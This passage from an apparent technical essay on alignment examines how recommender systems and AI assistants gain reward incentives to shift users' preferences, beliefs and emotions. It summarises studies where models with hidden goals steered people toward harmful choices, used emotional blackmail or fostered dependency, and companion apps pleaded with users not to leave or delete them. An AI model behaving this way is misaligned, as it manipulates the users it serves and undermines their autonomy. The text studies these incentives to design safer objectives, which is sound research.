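Farquhar and colleagues tested a remedy in the recommender simulation introduced earlier in connection with side effects. The simulation, adapted from work by David Krueger and co-authors, had 10 types of user and 10 types of article, with a click probability for each combination. Small neural networks chose which articles to show. A click earned the network a reward and made that type of user visit more often, and users became slightly more interested in any topic they saw. At regular intervals, the training procedure replaced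 the worst networks with copies of the best.

The copying step rewards influence over time. A network whose users have developed predictable tastes gets more clicks, so the procedure is more likely to copy it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore changed the score used to decide which networks to copy, computing it with the preferences users would have had under a baseline. Across 100 runs with different random seeds, this change slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy. Users' loyalty, which the method did not protect, changed at about the usual rate. The method added less than 15% to the training time.

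Users' preferences drifted even with random recommendations, but they drifted faster with accurate ones, because an accurate system keeps showing people the same topics. The researchers saw this with a rival method that moved networks between groups of users so that a network would benefit less from its own influence. Preferences drifted less at first, mainly because the networks were learning slowly. As the networks became more accurate, preferences came to drift more than with the other methods.

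This is reasonably good evidence that a path-specific objective can remove the reward for changing preferences without making a system much worse at its job. But the simulator's preferences were a table of 100 numbers that the researchers could read and reset, which they couldn't do with the preferences of a real café owner.

### A decision process with changing rewards

The models so far treat a preference as one more variable that changes over time. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, also keeps track of who is doing the judging. It has five parts:

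- a set of states s, which describe the world outside the person's mind
- a set Θ of cognitive states θ, which include anything that affects how the person evaluates events
- a set of actions a
- a transition model T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state

An ordinary decision process assigns one reward to each event. A DR-MDP can evaluate the same event under Bob's original preferences and under his converted ones, regardless of which he holds when the event happens. Carroll and colleagues call a process normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every θ the person could reach. Bob's and Diana's cases are both normatively ambiguous.

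If θ is added to the ordinary state and a single reward function is used, the designer still has to decide which θ to use to evaluate each step. Once that decision is made, a DR-MDP can always be rewritten as an ordinary decision process, if necessary by including the whole history in the state. Adding a preference node to a causal graph likewise makes the choice of standard visible, but the designer still has to make it.

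Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing. In the table, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he would hate the life once he had it. The example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

| Notion of alignment | Whose preferences count | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converts Bob if there are at least three steps |
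| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in bad starting preferences, and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had by then without the system | Gives no credit for improving on natural change, and makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how they change | Often permits only inaction |
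| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring all later steps | Serves clickbait, and can't carry out long plans |
| Privileged reward | A set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to pick the set, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could reach, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

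A café owner who rates the assistant at the end of the conversation is using the final reward objective, so persuasion earns 7. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual training of language models on human ratings also resembles final reward, since raters judge a reply after reading it. A frozen preference model uses initial reward. A path-specific objective whose baseline is a default policy is closest to natural shifts.

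Derek's case is therefore a problem for path-specific objectives. Without the assistant, Derek would never become a poet and would still want to be one. The protected score evaluates outcomes by those preferences, so the assistant earns reward for pushing him into a life he will hate. It gains nothing from the later change in his preferences, which is only a side effect. Carroll and colleagues still count this as an incentive to influence him, because their definition covers any case where every optimal policy changes the person's preferences compared with inaction. So their concept is closer to Carey's impact incentive than to the instrumental control incentive.

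### Planning further ahead, or less far

Training a system to maximise reward over only the next few steps can prevent manipulation, as Bob's example shows. Leaving him alone earns 10 points a step. If each step is scored by the preferences he has at that step, converting him loses 100 points at the first step and earns 100 at each later one. After two steps, conversion has earned a total of 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. After three, it leads by 100 to 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for people with two possible sets of preferences, where the change is permanent. If the changed person's long-run average reward exceeds the best available without the change, a system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

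But a short horizon can also encourage bad influence. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but later makes readers distrust the site, so only a system with a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it. A short horizon would also stop a tutor from teaching anything that takes several lessons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

### Preferences also affect what people do

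Scoring a system by the user's original preferences can still give it a reason to interfere with what the user does. Carroll and colleagues give an example from the kitchen game Overcooked, in which a person and a robot prepare soup together. They imagine a player who enjoys delivering finished dishes but not fetching onions, and who comes to like any task more by doing it. They score the robot by the player's original preferences. If the player fetched an onion, they might start to enjoy fetching onions and deliver fewer dishes, which would lower the robot's score. The robot therefore has a reason to block the player from reaching the onions, even when fetching one would help the team.

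The player's new preferences are not used for scoring here, but they still affect the score by changing what the player does. The same can happen in a conversation of several turns, where the owner's wants, like their mood, affect the next request. If easy requests lead to better plans, the assistant has a reason to encourage the owner to want something simple, even with a frozen rating model. As with mood, the full path-specific objective avoids this by using a prediction of what an owner with the baseline wants would have asked for.

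### One reply, several explanations

So far, the examples have assumed that the designer knows what the owner wants. Usually the designer sees only what the owner types, and the same reply can come from different combinations of belief and preference:

```
wants profit,         believes seating loses money  --> "I'd rather have a kiosk."
wants free evenings,  believes seating makes money  --> "I'd rather have a kiosk."
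```

The difference matters if the designer protects preferences but not beliefs. Suppose the owner wrote this reply after the persuasive message. If the owner learned from the message that seating loses money, the change came through a permitted path and the kiosk plan scores 7. If the message made the owner want less, the plan scores 3. The candid message scores 6 either way, so which message scores higher depends on the designer's guess about whether the persuasive one changed the owner's beliefs or preferences.

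A follow-up question would often help. An owner who says they would want seating if it made money has probably changed a belief rather than a preference. This inference relies on the owner answering sincerely and knowing what they want. A general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that some such assumption is unavoidable. The paper models a person as a reward function plus a planner that turns preferences into behaviour. The planner includes biases and other departures from rationality, of which false beliefs are one cause. The paper then supposes that an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

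Even this observer can't work out what the person wants. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that produces the behaviour from that reward function. Three explanations always fit:

- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds.
- The person wants nothing in particular and simply behaves that way.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do, and always chooses the worst option by their own standards.

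Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these three absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and by this measure all three are about as short as any explanation can be. A sensible account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, and the paper argues, but doesn't prove, that sensible explanations are longer.

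*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, concludes that two explanations that make identical predictions keep the same relative probability however much data arrives. Which explanation is true matters a great deal for giving the owner a good plan, even though it makes no difference to predicting the owner's replies.

People nevertheless judge each other's preferences, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and a designer has to build some of them into any preference node. I don't think this is very alarming, because many of the assumptions are uncontroversial, such as that the owner doesn't want the café to fail. They cause trouble when sensible people could disagree, for example about whether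 the owner wants less or has learned something.

### What choices can reveal

Later work gets further by accepting such an assumption from the start. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use the standard model of how people compare two replies:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

r is the hidden reward a person gives each reply, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. If r(A) is one point higher than the other reply's reward, the person picks A about 73% of the time. This model assumes a planner that usually chooses the better option but makes random mistakes.

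Given that model, the difference between r(A) and r(B) can be recovered if three further conditions hold. First, the recorded choice must be the one the person would make when shown that pair. Second, no hidden factor may affect both what people see and what they prefer. Third, every combination of prompt and replies must have some chance of appearing. When the replies share a few underlying features, it is enough for every combination of those features to have some chance of appearing.

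Ordinary chat data easily violates the condition about hidden factors, because users write their own prompts. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about obscure topics, get answers full of jargon, and also like jargon. Café owners who are already discouraged might ask about smaller plans and rate them highly. In the logs, suggesting a kiosk would then seem to please owners in general. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) likewise warns that selective data makes preferences hard to identify. Randomly assigning prompts and replies would fix this, but it wouldn't show whether a reply had changed an owner's beliefs or their wants, since r combines the two.

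Even perfect data would reveal only differences in reward, not absolute levels. With these differences, we can compare two plans by one set of preferences, such as the 6 and the 3 in the top row of the café table. We can't compare the 7 that the owner gives the kiosk after being persuaded with the 6 that the owner gave the café before, so the owner's choices don't show that persuasion left them better off. A system trained on ratings makes this comparison anyway, by treating a point given before persuasion as equal to a point given after it.

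### Limiting the size and speed of change

A more modest approach is to limit how much a system may change a person's preferences, without deciding which changes are good. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes one cap on the total change over a period and another on the change at each step. The appropriate baseline for comparison depends on the setting. For an educational system, it might be how much a human tutor would have changed the student's preferences.

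Where preferences are hidden, the proposal measures change by comparing what the person would do in a fixed situation before and after. This raises the identification problem again, because learning that seating loses money also changes what the owner would do. A useful lesson about rent could use up all the change the caps allow. The caps also don't distinguish an owner who settles for less from one who outgrows an old ambition. But slow change gives both owners time to talk it over with someone other than the assistant.

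## Emotions as nodes

In the café graph, one node, E, stands for everything the owner feels, but feelings differ in how long they last and what they affect. A momentary emotion, such as alarm at a rent figure, is about something in particular and usually passes within minutes. It mainly affects what the owner notices and does next. A mood can last for hours or days without being about anything, and it affects how the owner judges whatever comes up, including the assistant's work. An attachment to the assistant builds up over weeks and affects whether the owner comes back, confides in it and acts on its advice.

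Enjoyment and attachment can move in opposite directions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025), 2,028 British adults chatted every weekday for four weeks with one of five versions of Meta's Llama model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. On a 100-point scale, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, they reported increasing sadness when each week's conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

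An assistant trained on ratings of single chats therefore has an incentive to produce the early enjoyment, while one trained on return visits has an incentive to produce attachment. If a designer protects only mood, the incentive to produce attachment remains.

Attachment also consists partly of beliefs and preferences. The questionnaire in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) covers both whether people would be sad and anxious about losing their connection with an AI and whether they regard it as their emotional companion. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), Shi and Fang argue that good experiences change what people believe an AI can offer emotionally, and so where they next turn for support. Shi and Fang report that five minutes a day of personal conversation over 28 days reduced people's preference for human support by 10.3% and raised their preference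 for AI support by 11.6%.

Mood and attachment affect each other too. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites earlier research in which distressed and isolated people became attached to chatbots that gave them emotional support. In the other direction, a participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad while confiding in an AI because they seemed to have nobody else to tell.

### What causes an emotion and what it changes

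Appraisal theories explain emotions by how people judge events against their goals and desires. The owner fears the café's failure only if they believe it may fail and would mind if it did. The node for fear therefore needs an arrow from a belief and another from a preference.

Suppose the owner's fear equals their estimate of the probability of failure multiplied by how much failure would matter to them, from 0 to 10. An owner who estimates a 40% chance of failure and rates its importance at 10 has a fear of 4. An assistant could halve this fear by repairing the plan, so that the owner correctly estimates a 20% chance. It could also hide the worst figures, so that the owner wrongly estimates a 20% chance, or persuade the owner to care half as much. The fear node has a value of 2 in all three cases, so judging whether the relief is good requires looking at the nodes upstream of it.

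Emotions also act on the mind that produced them. Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali (2013), in *Affect Control Processes*, cite research showing that they affect attention, perception and decisions. A frightened owner may fix on the sentence about bankruptcy and skip the paragraph on how to avoid it, which leaves them believing that failure is even more likely. This creates a loop from belief to fear to attention and back to belief, and a causal graph can't contain loops. The usual solution is to give each variable one copy per turn:

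```
message 1                         --> belief 1
belief 1, wants 1, tone 1         --> fear 1
fear 1, message 2                 --> attention 2
belief 1, message 2, attention 2  --> belief 2
belief 2, wants 2, tone 2, fear 1 --> fear 2
fear 2, mood 2                    --> rating
```

When each variable has a separate copy at each time step, fear at step 1 affects belief at step 2 but not belief at step 1, so the arrows always run forward in time. The arrow from one copy of an emotion to the next can also represent how long the emotion lasts, with a weak arrow for a flash of alarm and a strong one for a mood. Modeling attachment requires copies that continue from one conversation to the next, so the designer has to link a user's sessions.

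One copy per turn can still be too coarse. An owner frightened by the first line of a long message may skim the rest, going through the whole loop within one turn. In the graph above, the resulting belief would appear as a direct effect of the message. A designer who protected fear would therefore still reward a change of belief that fear had caused. Dividing the message into paragraphs, each with its own copies, would fix this but make the model much larger.

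### BayesAct, a dialogue model with sentiments

Hoey and colleagues built BayesAct, a complete dialogue model centred on emotion. It combines a POMDP with affect control theory, the sociological theory that people in a culture share sentiments about kinds of people and behaviour. Researchers measure these sentiments on three scales from −4.3 to 4.3: bad to good, weak to strong, and calm to excited. English speakers rate a professor at about 1.7, 1.8 and 0.5, and a student at about 1.8, 0.7 and 1.2. They therefore see a student as about as good as a professor, but weaker and a little more excited.

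Events create temporary impressions that can differ from these lasting sentiments. A professor who yells at a student seems much less nice than professors in general, and more excited. The theory calls the mismatch deflection and measures it as

D = Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − τᵢ)²

where f is the lasting sentiment, τ is the temporary impression and the weights w are usually 1. If yelling moved the impression of the professor to −0.3, 1.5 and 2.0, the professor's part of the sum would be 4 + 0.09 + 2.25 = 6.34. The full sum also covers the student and the behaviour. People find deflection unpleasant, according to the theory, and act to keep it low, so professors advise students far more often than they yell at them.

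BayesAct adds a hidden variable, Y, to the dialogue model. Y consists of 18 numbers that represent lasting sentiments and temporary impressions about the system, the user and the latest behaviour. The model assumes that identities change slowly, and it gives each possible behaviour a probability that falls exponentially as its deflection rises. Y describes the interaction from the system's side and doesn't record what the user feels, so a pupil's frustration, for example, would be a separate variable in the ordinary state.

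Actions in BayesAct have two parts, what the system does and how it does it. A tutor can set the same exercise as a command, with a manner of −0.1, 1.3 and 1.6, or as a suggestion, with a manner of 1.8, 1.4 and 0.8. The manner affects sentiments, which affect how the task goes. Hoey and colleagues apply BayesAct to an exam tutor and a handwashing aid for people with dementia, and in both they assume that users make faster progress when deflection is low.

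The reward also has two parts, one for progress on the task and one for low deflection. The second part rewards the system for a smooth interaction even if it doesn't help with the task. Low deflection means that events fit expectations, which isn't the same as a good mood. BayesAct learns the user's identity during the interaction, and if it inferred that a pupil was a hopeless case, treating the pupil as hopeless could keep deflection low. A designer could drop the deflection part of the reward and keep the arrow from sentiments to progress, so that the tutor's manner would earn reward only by helping the pupil learn.

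A designer could also separate content from manner instead of protecting mood as a whole. The owner's mood would be computed as if the assistant had delivered its actual content in a fixed, plain manner. The assistant would then get no credit for a warm tone, but it would get credit for the owner's relief at a better plan. However, it could still gain by picking cheerful facts, because it chooses the content.

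### Evidence that emotion carries influence

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied 233 people making either financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least ten turns. One version of the model was neutral, another had a hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics. The table gives the share of decisions that shifted to a harmful option, including shifts from one harmful option to another:

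| Type of decision | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The word "emotional" describes the decisions here, and the researchers did not measure what participants felt. The version with the list of tactics did rely on feelings, most often by associating the harmful option with pleasure, which it did in 45.8% of its replies about emotional decisions and 29.8% of those about financial ones. But the list made no difference to the share of harmful shifts. Both manipulative versions were also instructed to reason about the user's emotions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of emotional appeals. The experiment is strong evidence that an assistant with a hidden goal can sway people on emotional matters, but weak evidence that it does so through their feelings.

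*CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) examined which strategies models choose when they have a reason to steer someone. A simulated user discussed one of 1,000 dilemmas with a model for four turns, and an AI judge scored the model from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to pursue an outcome, such as a particular choice or a longer conversation, its scores rose for two emotional strategies, by 0.70 for encouraging dependency and 0.36 for emotional blackmail, and fell for fabrication and false authority. An instruction to be objective and respect the user's autonomy lowered the two emotional scores by 1.41 and 1.03 respectively.

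OpenAI's GPT-5.4 barely changed between the two instructions. Its scores for the most overt strategies stayed the same, and simulated users resisted it about equally well. A steering goal therefore doesn't always lead a model to use emotional pressure, and training can probably make this less likely. Across all 13 models in the study, emotional blackmail was the strategy most strongly associated with users giving way, with a correlation of −0.81 between its score and user resistance. An AI model played the user, so this correlation is poor evidence about people.

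Research on companion apps provides more direct evidence about feelings. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps. Five responded with emotional appeals to stay, 37.4% of the time on average. The sixth, which its makers designed for wellbeing, never did. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) collected public reports from users whose companions had generated pleas not to be deleted.

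De Freitas and colleagues then had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. People who got a neutral farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages, while those who got a hint that the companion had one more thing to tell them sent 3.60. Four other kinds of appeal averaged between 0.93 and 1.59. In a follow-up experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

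In the follow-up, the hint raised people's curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but left their enjoyment unchanged, so enjoyment does not explain why they stayed. In the first experiment, the more forceful appeals made people angry, and angry people sent more messages, often to object. Guilt explained none of the effect. If an app were rewarded for longer conversations, a graph with a single node for good or bad mood would leave out curiosity. It would also get the direction of anger's effect wrong, because a designer would expect a worse mood to shorten the chat.

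The evidence about which emotion led people to stay is weaker than the evidence that the appeals made them stay. The researchers assigned the farewells at random, but people reported their feelings afterwards, and some other trait could have affected both the feelings and the decision to stay. Beliefs also matter, since people who suspected manipulation were less likely to stay out of curiosity, according to a summary of the research in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026).

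### Comfort, calm and encouragement

These experiments make a good case for protecting emotions, but there are conversations in which changing someone's emotions is the right thing to do.

A user whose father has just died has no plan to repair, so nothing in the graph corresponds to W. If the designer protects mood, a thoughtful reply and a curt one get the same score. The assistant may still be kind because of its earlier training, but this objective doesn't reward kindness. If the designer leaves mood open, the assistant also earns reward for false comfort, such as assuring the user that the father felt no pain when it has no way of knowing. A reasonable compromise is to protect the user's beliefs about the death and leave mood open. The assistant would then earn reward for comfort that comes from being listened to, but not for comfort that comes from a new belief about the death. But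 this also removes the reward for consoling the user with true facts, such as that an earlier diagnosis wouldn't have saved him.

Panic raises a different problem because it affects what a person can do. Suppose the café owner has until midnight to answer a tax demand and is panicking. The answer takes ten steps, and the assistant's reward is the number the owner completes. A calm owner completes nine steps with full instructions and seven with a short checklist. A panicking owner gets lost in the full instructions after four steps but completes six with the checklist. Reassurance would calm the owner.

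| Message | Steps actually completed | Score if the baseline owner is panicking | Score if the baseline owner is calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance, then full instructions | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Full instructions only | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Short checklist only | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The first message is the best for the owner. If the designer protects mood by freezing it at its starting value, the checklist scores highest, because the calculation gives no credit for calming the owner. The designer might instead set mood to what it would be after a competent adviser had calmed the owner. The first two messages then tie, and the assistant has no reason to include the reassurance because the score already assumes a calm owner. Neither baseline rewards the assistant for calming the owner first, so the designer should leave this emotion unprotected. That is fairly safe when the reward is completed steps, since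 a soothing message that doesn't help with the tax demand earns no reward.

A tutor with a discouraged pupil is in a similar position, provided that the reward is a later test score. Encouragement improves the pupil's mood, a better mood leads to more effort, and effort raises the score. The trouble starts when the reward also includes the pupil's rating:

```
message    --> mood
mood       --> effort --> test score --> reward
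mood       --> rating --> reward
```

A designer would like to allow the path through effort and block the one through the rating. But mood is a recanting witness, like the reply in the two-turn café conversation, so experiments alone can't determine the score in general. It is much simpler to leave the rating out of the reward and allow paths through mood. The pupil's beliefs about their own ability need separate attention, because empty praise might also produce effort for a while. Pointing out that the pupil solved the last three problems is safer, since it gives them an accurate reason to feel better.

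### How stable are feelings?

Mood seemed the least stable of the five variables considered earlier because it changes after almost every message. Most of these changes are small and fade before doing much harm. A dip in mood after bad news about the rent is an ordinary part of getting advice, but the same dip could matter a great deal to someone who is already severely depressed.

Attachment fades less readily, and it may be less stable than it looks. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, sadness at the end of conversations grew for every version of the model, including those made cold and formal. Shi and Fang argue that people often come to depend on AI for emotional support by accident, after turning to a general-purpose assistant for practical help. If so, an assistant with no incentive to create attachment would still create some. Protection is worthwhile because the relationship-seeking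 versions produced more attachment, but limiting total attachment would also require something else, such as a cap on change or regular checks on how users are doing.

The best baseline depends on the kind of feeling. Holding a momentary emotion constant makes little sense after the first few minutes, because alarm, for example, normally subsides by itself. It is more realistic to assume that the emotion fades at some rate, although grief and exam nerves fade at very different rates. For mood, a plain, courteous answer is a better baseline than silence, which would probably make a grieving person feel worse. For attachment, the baseline has to cover weeks of use, and the natural choice is the attachment people would have formed to a formal assistant that did the same practical work.

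### When changing mood is the service

People who use an emotional-support system want it to affect how they feel. Protecting their mood from the system's influence would mean no longer rewarding the system for the help they came for. But rewarding any improvement in mood would favour whatever cheers people up fastest. Recent systems try to find out what kind of help the person needs.

In *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that the same visible emotion can call for different responses. Of two people who sound equally sad, one may want practical advice and the other may only want someone to listen. Their system keeps several written guesses about the user's need. After each reply from the user, a language model calculates how likely a user with each need would be to write it, and the system converts these likelihoods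 into probabilities for the guesses.

The system then drafts several responses and gives each one two scores. The first measures how well the response fits stored notes on what worked in earlier conversations. The second measures how differently users with different needs would react to it. During training, the system prefers responses that score low on the first measure and high on the second, to learn something new. In use, it adds the two scores.

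The second score avoids a problem with PUMA, the counselling system whose shortened formula could reward making people predictable. If a message would upset every user in the same way, their predicted reactions would be alike and the message would score zero. But the score might favour a provocative remark that hurts only some users, because their reactions would reveal so much about them. Xu and colleagues tested the system on simulated users, whom such a remark does not harm.

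A node for the user's need gives the designer something better to reward than improved mood. Someone who needed to talk about a death may get what they came for and still be sad afterwards. But the need is hidden, and the assistant can influence it. For example, a user who wanted help making up with a friend could come to want only the assistant's sympathy. The designer should therefore score the conversation by the need the user arrived with, or by a later need that the user reached without pressure.

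Attachment is harder to handle. Kirk and colleagues assigned some participants to talk about personal matters and others to debate policy. Those who talked about personal matters relied on the assistant more, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Good support may well produce some of this reliance, so a support system should leave mood open but protect attachment, at least when its reward includes return visits. To compute the score, the designer has to predict how much a message would have comforted someone who was not attached to the assistant. New users can provide that data for a first conversation. By the fourth week, few unattached users may remain, because those who never became attached are the most likely to have stopped using the service.

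## How finely to divide the user's mind

The café graph began with two mental nodes, overconfidence and mood. Since then there have been reasons to add trust, self-belief, goals, passing wants, fear, curiosity and attachment, and a designer could divide each of those further. At some point, some variables have to share a node, and the choice of which ones affects what the assistant earns reward for, even if the designer protects every mental node in the graph.

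### Two kinds of cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. Unknown to them, total cholesterol consists of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Diets change the two in different proportions, so experiments with different diets give different results.

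The table shows two versions of the example, with invented risks:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease, version 1 | Risk of heart disease, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% | 10% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% | 30% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% | 30% |
| High | High | High | 30% | 80% |

In version 1, a doctor who brings a patient's total cholesterol to medium may have produced a risk of 10% or 80%. Spirtes and Scheines call this an ambiguous manipulation, because the total doesn't determine the values of the underlying variables that affect the heart. Someone asked about the effect of medium cholesterol could honestly give both figures, average them, weighted by how common each mix is, or say that they can't tell. A randomised trial would give a single figure, but that figure would depend on the diet or drug used, and the results wouldn't show this dependence.

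### Merging overconfidence and mood

Suppose the café's designer merges overconfidence and mood into one node for the owner's attitude, T = B + E. With the original rating, W + B + E, the merge makes no difference in a single turn, because a point of overconfidence and a point of mood each add one point to the rating. But suppose mood counts three times as much, making the rating W + B + 3E.

A message might criticize the plan a bit more than it deserves while being very kind to the owner. It lowers B by 1 and raises E by 1. T doesn't change, but the rating goes up by 2.

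| Message | W | B | E | T | Rating | Score with T protected | Score with B and E protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Kind but discouraging | 6 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Kind but discouraging, with a worse plan | 5 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

Pearl's formula for a direct effect compares ratings among users for whom the protected node has the same value. All three messages leave T at 0, so the formula treats the extra points as if they had come through a permitted path. The assistant can give the owner a worse plan and still score higher than it would with the candid message.

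The designer might not be able to detect this from the data. If every flattering message in the logs raises mood by three points for each point of overconfidence, T predicts ratings perfectly, with ratings rising 2.5 points for each point of T. Training then produces messages that change B and E in other proportions, and rewards those that raise the rating without changing T.

### When merging is harmless

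In version 2 of the cholesterol example, both ways of reaching a medium total give a risk of 30%, so a doctor needs only the total to predict heart disease. More generally, merging variables is harmless only if everything downstream depends on them only through the merged value. For the café owner, any two combinations of B and E with the same T would have to lead to the same rating, reply and later states of mind, given the same message and plan.

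The "everything downstream" condition is hard to meet. In both versions, HDL also causes a second disease, which affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of those with low HDL. The effect of a medium total on that disease is therefore still ambiguous, even in version 2. The same problem arises in conversations. Suppose the rating is the plain sum again, but half of any lift in mood wears off by the next turn while overconfidence stays. An owner with B = 1 and E = 3 and an owner with B = 3 and E = 1 both start at T = 4, but the first drops to 2.5 and the second to 3.5. The merged node is therefore enough to predict the first rating but not the next one.

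Whether a merger is harmless also depends on which messages the assistant can send. According to *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), clustering variables makes sense only if they "work the same way" under the allowable interventions, which in a conversation are those messages. An assistant that picks from twenty fixed replies might never separate overconfidence from mood, so a merged node could be good enough. A language model that writes freely has far more ways to separate them.

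Merging variables can even make the direction of an arrow ambiguous. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives an abstract example with two averages, each made of two variables, where one variable in each average affects the other average. In the café, confidence in the plan might make the owner excited about opening, while general cheerfulness might make them more confident in their own judgement. If the designer merges the two kinds of confidence into one variable, and excitement and cheerfulness into another called mood, confidence will look like a cause of mood after a message about the plan, but like an effect of mood after a joke. According to the paper, it is doubtful that the variables people discuss in everyday life usually meet even a weak consistency condition.

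A designer may not need to meet the condition exactly, though. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes a measure of how far a merged model is from being a valid summary of a detailed one. If mood counted 1.1 times as much as overconfidence instead of three times, the kind but discouraging message would gain only 0.1 points from the merger, too little to make up for a noticeably worse plan. But a message that moved B and E by ten points each in opposite directions would gain one point, so the designer also needs to know how far apart messages can push them.

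### Fat-handed messages

The designer can fix this by splitting T back into B and E, but to treat the two differently, they have to know what each does separately. Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, argues that this is very hard to find out for causes inside the mind. An experimenter can test fairly easily whether a message affects mood by sending messages at random. Testing whether mood affects the rating is much harder, because nobody can assign moods at random.

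Eronen's first premise is that psychological interventions are usually "fat-handed", meaning they change several variables at once. They are also soft: they push a variable up or down without fixing its value, so its usual causes still affect it. Another premise is that psychological measurement is too poor to show how much an intervention changed each variable. Isolating one cause also requires holding the others fixed, and experimenters can realistically do this only for groups, by making the groups alike on average. Finally, findings about groups don't establish what causes what in a particular person.

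If Eronen is right, no message can change the owner's overconfidence without also changing their mood. A sobering figure about the rent might lower both B (overconfidence) and E (mood) by 1, which lowers the rating by 4 points when mood has a weight of 3. A designer who thought the message had changed only B would conclude that each point of overconfidence adds four points to the rating, when it adds one.

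Psychologists try to catch such mistakes with manipulation checks, which measure whether an experiment changed the state it was meant to change. *Making inferential leaps* points out that a good manipulation should also leave other states unchanged. Confirming that the owner's overconfidence fell doesn't show that their mood stayed the same.

Fat-handed messages can still be informative if they change the variables in different proportions. Write b and e for the number of rating points that each point of B and E adds. The rent figure and the kind but discouraging message give two equations:

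−b − e = −4

−b + e = 2

The solution gives the correct values, b = 1 and e = 3. Two messages were enough to find them, although neither changed only one variable. The method works only if the effects are additive, neither message changed anything else that affects the rating, and the designer measured the changes in B and E accurately. Eronen's doubts about measurement apply to the last condition. *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) gives a similar caution about soft interventions, which help researchers discover which variables affect which but are less useful for working out the size of an effect.

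The objection is strongest when the designer protects only one of the two variables. If the designer protects both, computing the score requires predicting the rating with B and E at their baseline values. It doesn't matter how much of the rating depends on each, or whether one affects the other. The designer still has to separate their effects from that of the plan's quality, but someone else can partly assess that quality by inspecting the plan.

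The premise about individuals is also less damaging here, because training adds up rewards over many users. But Spirtes notes in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that a manipulation can change every individual and leave the population's distribution the same. A message that made every timid owner cocky and every cocky owner timid would do this if there were equal numbers of each.

### Counterfactuals without experiments

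A defender of path-specific objectives can reply that the score does not require anyone to carry out these experiments. It depends on what the rating would have been if B had taken its baseline value, and that question can have an answer even if nobody can produce the situation. In *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, Rescorla (2018) defends the view that psychology explains what people do by specifying how their behaviour would have differed if an intervention had altered their psychological states.

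In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong makes the reply more precise. An ideal intervention on B would override everything that normally determines B, affect the rating only through B, and be unrelated to any other cause of the rating. An ordinary message doesn't meet these conditions, because it also affects the rating through mood and the plan. But Dong argues that an ideal intervention need only be conceivable to define an effect. For example, physicists can work out what would happen to the tides if the moon were twice as far away, although nobody can move it.

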